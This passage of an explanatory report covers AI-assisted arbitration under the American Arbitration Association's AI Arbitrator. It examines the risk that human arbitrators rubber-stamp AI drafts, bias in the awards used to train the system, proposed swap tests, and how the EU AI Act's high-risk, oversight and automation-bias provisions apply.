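The parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft. Afterwards they can ask the arbitrator to fix only clerical, typographical or calculation errors. The award is binding unless they agreed at the start that it would be advisory.

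The association says the AI does not decide cases on its own, yet its rules have the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI. Both can be true if arbitrators actually rethink each case. They may be under some pressure not to, since the $2,500 has to cover both their pay and the association's fees, and the award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. The association reports that costs are 35 to 45 per cent lower and that cases are resolved 20 to 25 per cent faster.

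The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would want to know whether human review had confirmed or overturned the AI's decision in each case. If arbitrators rarely changed the AI's drafts, either the drafts could be good or the arbitrators could be inattentive. The association could find out which by having some arbitrators decide a sample of cases before seeing the draft. If 80 per cent of these arbitrators reached the AI's result, and 95 per cent of those who read the draft first did, reading the draft first would be changing the result in about 15 cases in every 100.

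The rules on bias apply only to the human arbitrator. The arbitrator must disclose any bias, financial interest or relationship that might raise doubts, and the association will replace the arbitrator if a party objects on such grounds. No similar duty applies to whoever wrote the AI's instructions or picked the 1,500 awards. If contractors won most of those awards, for example, the AI may have learned to predict that contractors will win. Once both parties have agreed to use the AI, neither party alone has a right to have it replaced.

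According to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, an internal AI Governance Committee oversees compliance, ethics and the model's output. The association has no claim in the disputes, so it is a better author than a party would be. Published swap tests would let outsiders check its work.

Courts may begin to examine how much arbitrators rely on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an arbitral award because the arbitrator relied too heavily on AI. Law360 asks how anyone could detect such reliance without obvious signs like invented citations. A signed award doesn't show how long the arbitrator spent on it.

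### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats many AI adjudicators as high-risk. As quoted by the law firm Aceris Law, the high-risk category covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts, and systems "used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". Recital 61 limits the second group to proceedings with legal effects for the parties. It also says that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but do not create duties of their own, so this sentence does not by itself ban automatic verdicts.

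The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classifies a system that drafts decisions in small claims cases as high-risk, however simple the cases, because drafting comes so close to making the decision. But software that assigns cases to judges by workload or specialisation is not high-risk. A supplier cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking modules if their combined output may influence the result. By this reasoning, a system that drafts arbitral awards would very likely be high-risk if offered in the EU. It is less clear whether settling a bet on a politician's suit counts as dispute resolution.

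The main duties fall on the provider, roughly the organisation that develops the system or markets it under its own name. The provider must manage risks, examine the data for harmful biases, document the design and keep logs. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the design must also allow people to oversee the system. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of the Act's explicit mention of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of this tendency, but awareness may not be enough for them to resist it.

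The Act does not mention prompt authors, but it can apply to them. Anyone who gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes a provider, so a court that wrote its own prompt to make a chatbot draft judgments would probably take on the provider's duties.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national oversight. It also gives organisations that use high-risk systems the existing permission to process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This makes some audits easier, because an auditor needs such data to compare error rates by ethnicity, for example.

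The Act covers biases that endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Favouring large companies over small ones does not obviously do any of these, although EU law makes access to an impartial tribunal a fundamental right. The Act also sets no limit on how many verdicts may change in a swap test. If the auditor reported 24 changes in 200 cases, 20 of them in favour of large companies, a regulator would have to decide whether that was too many.
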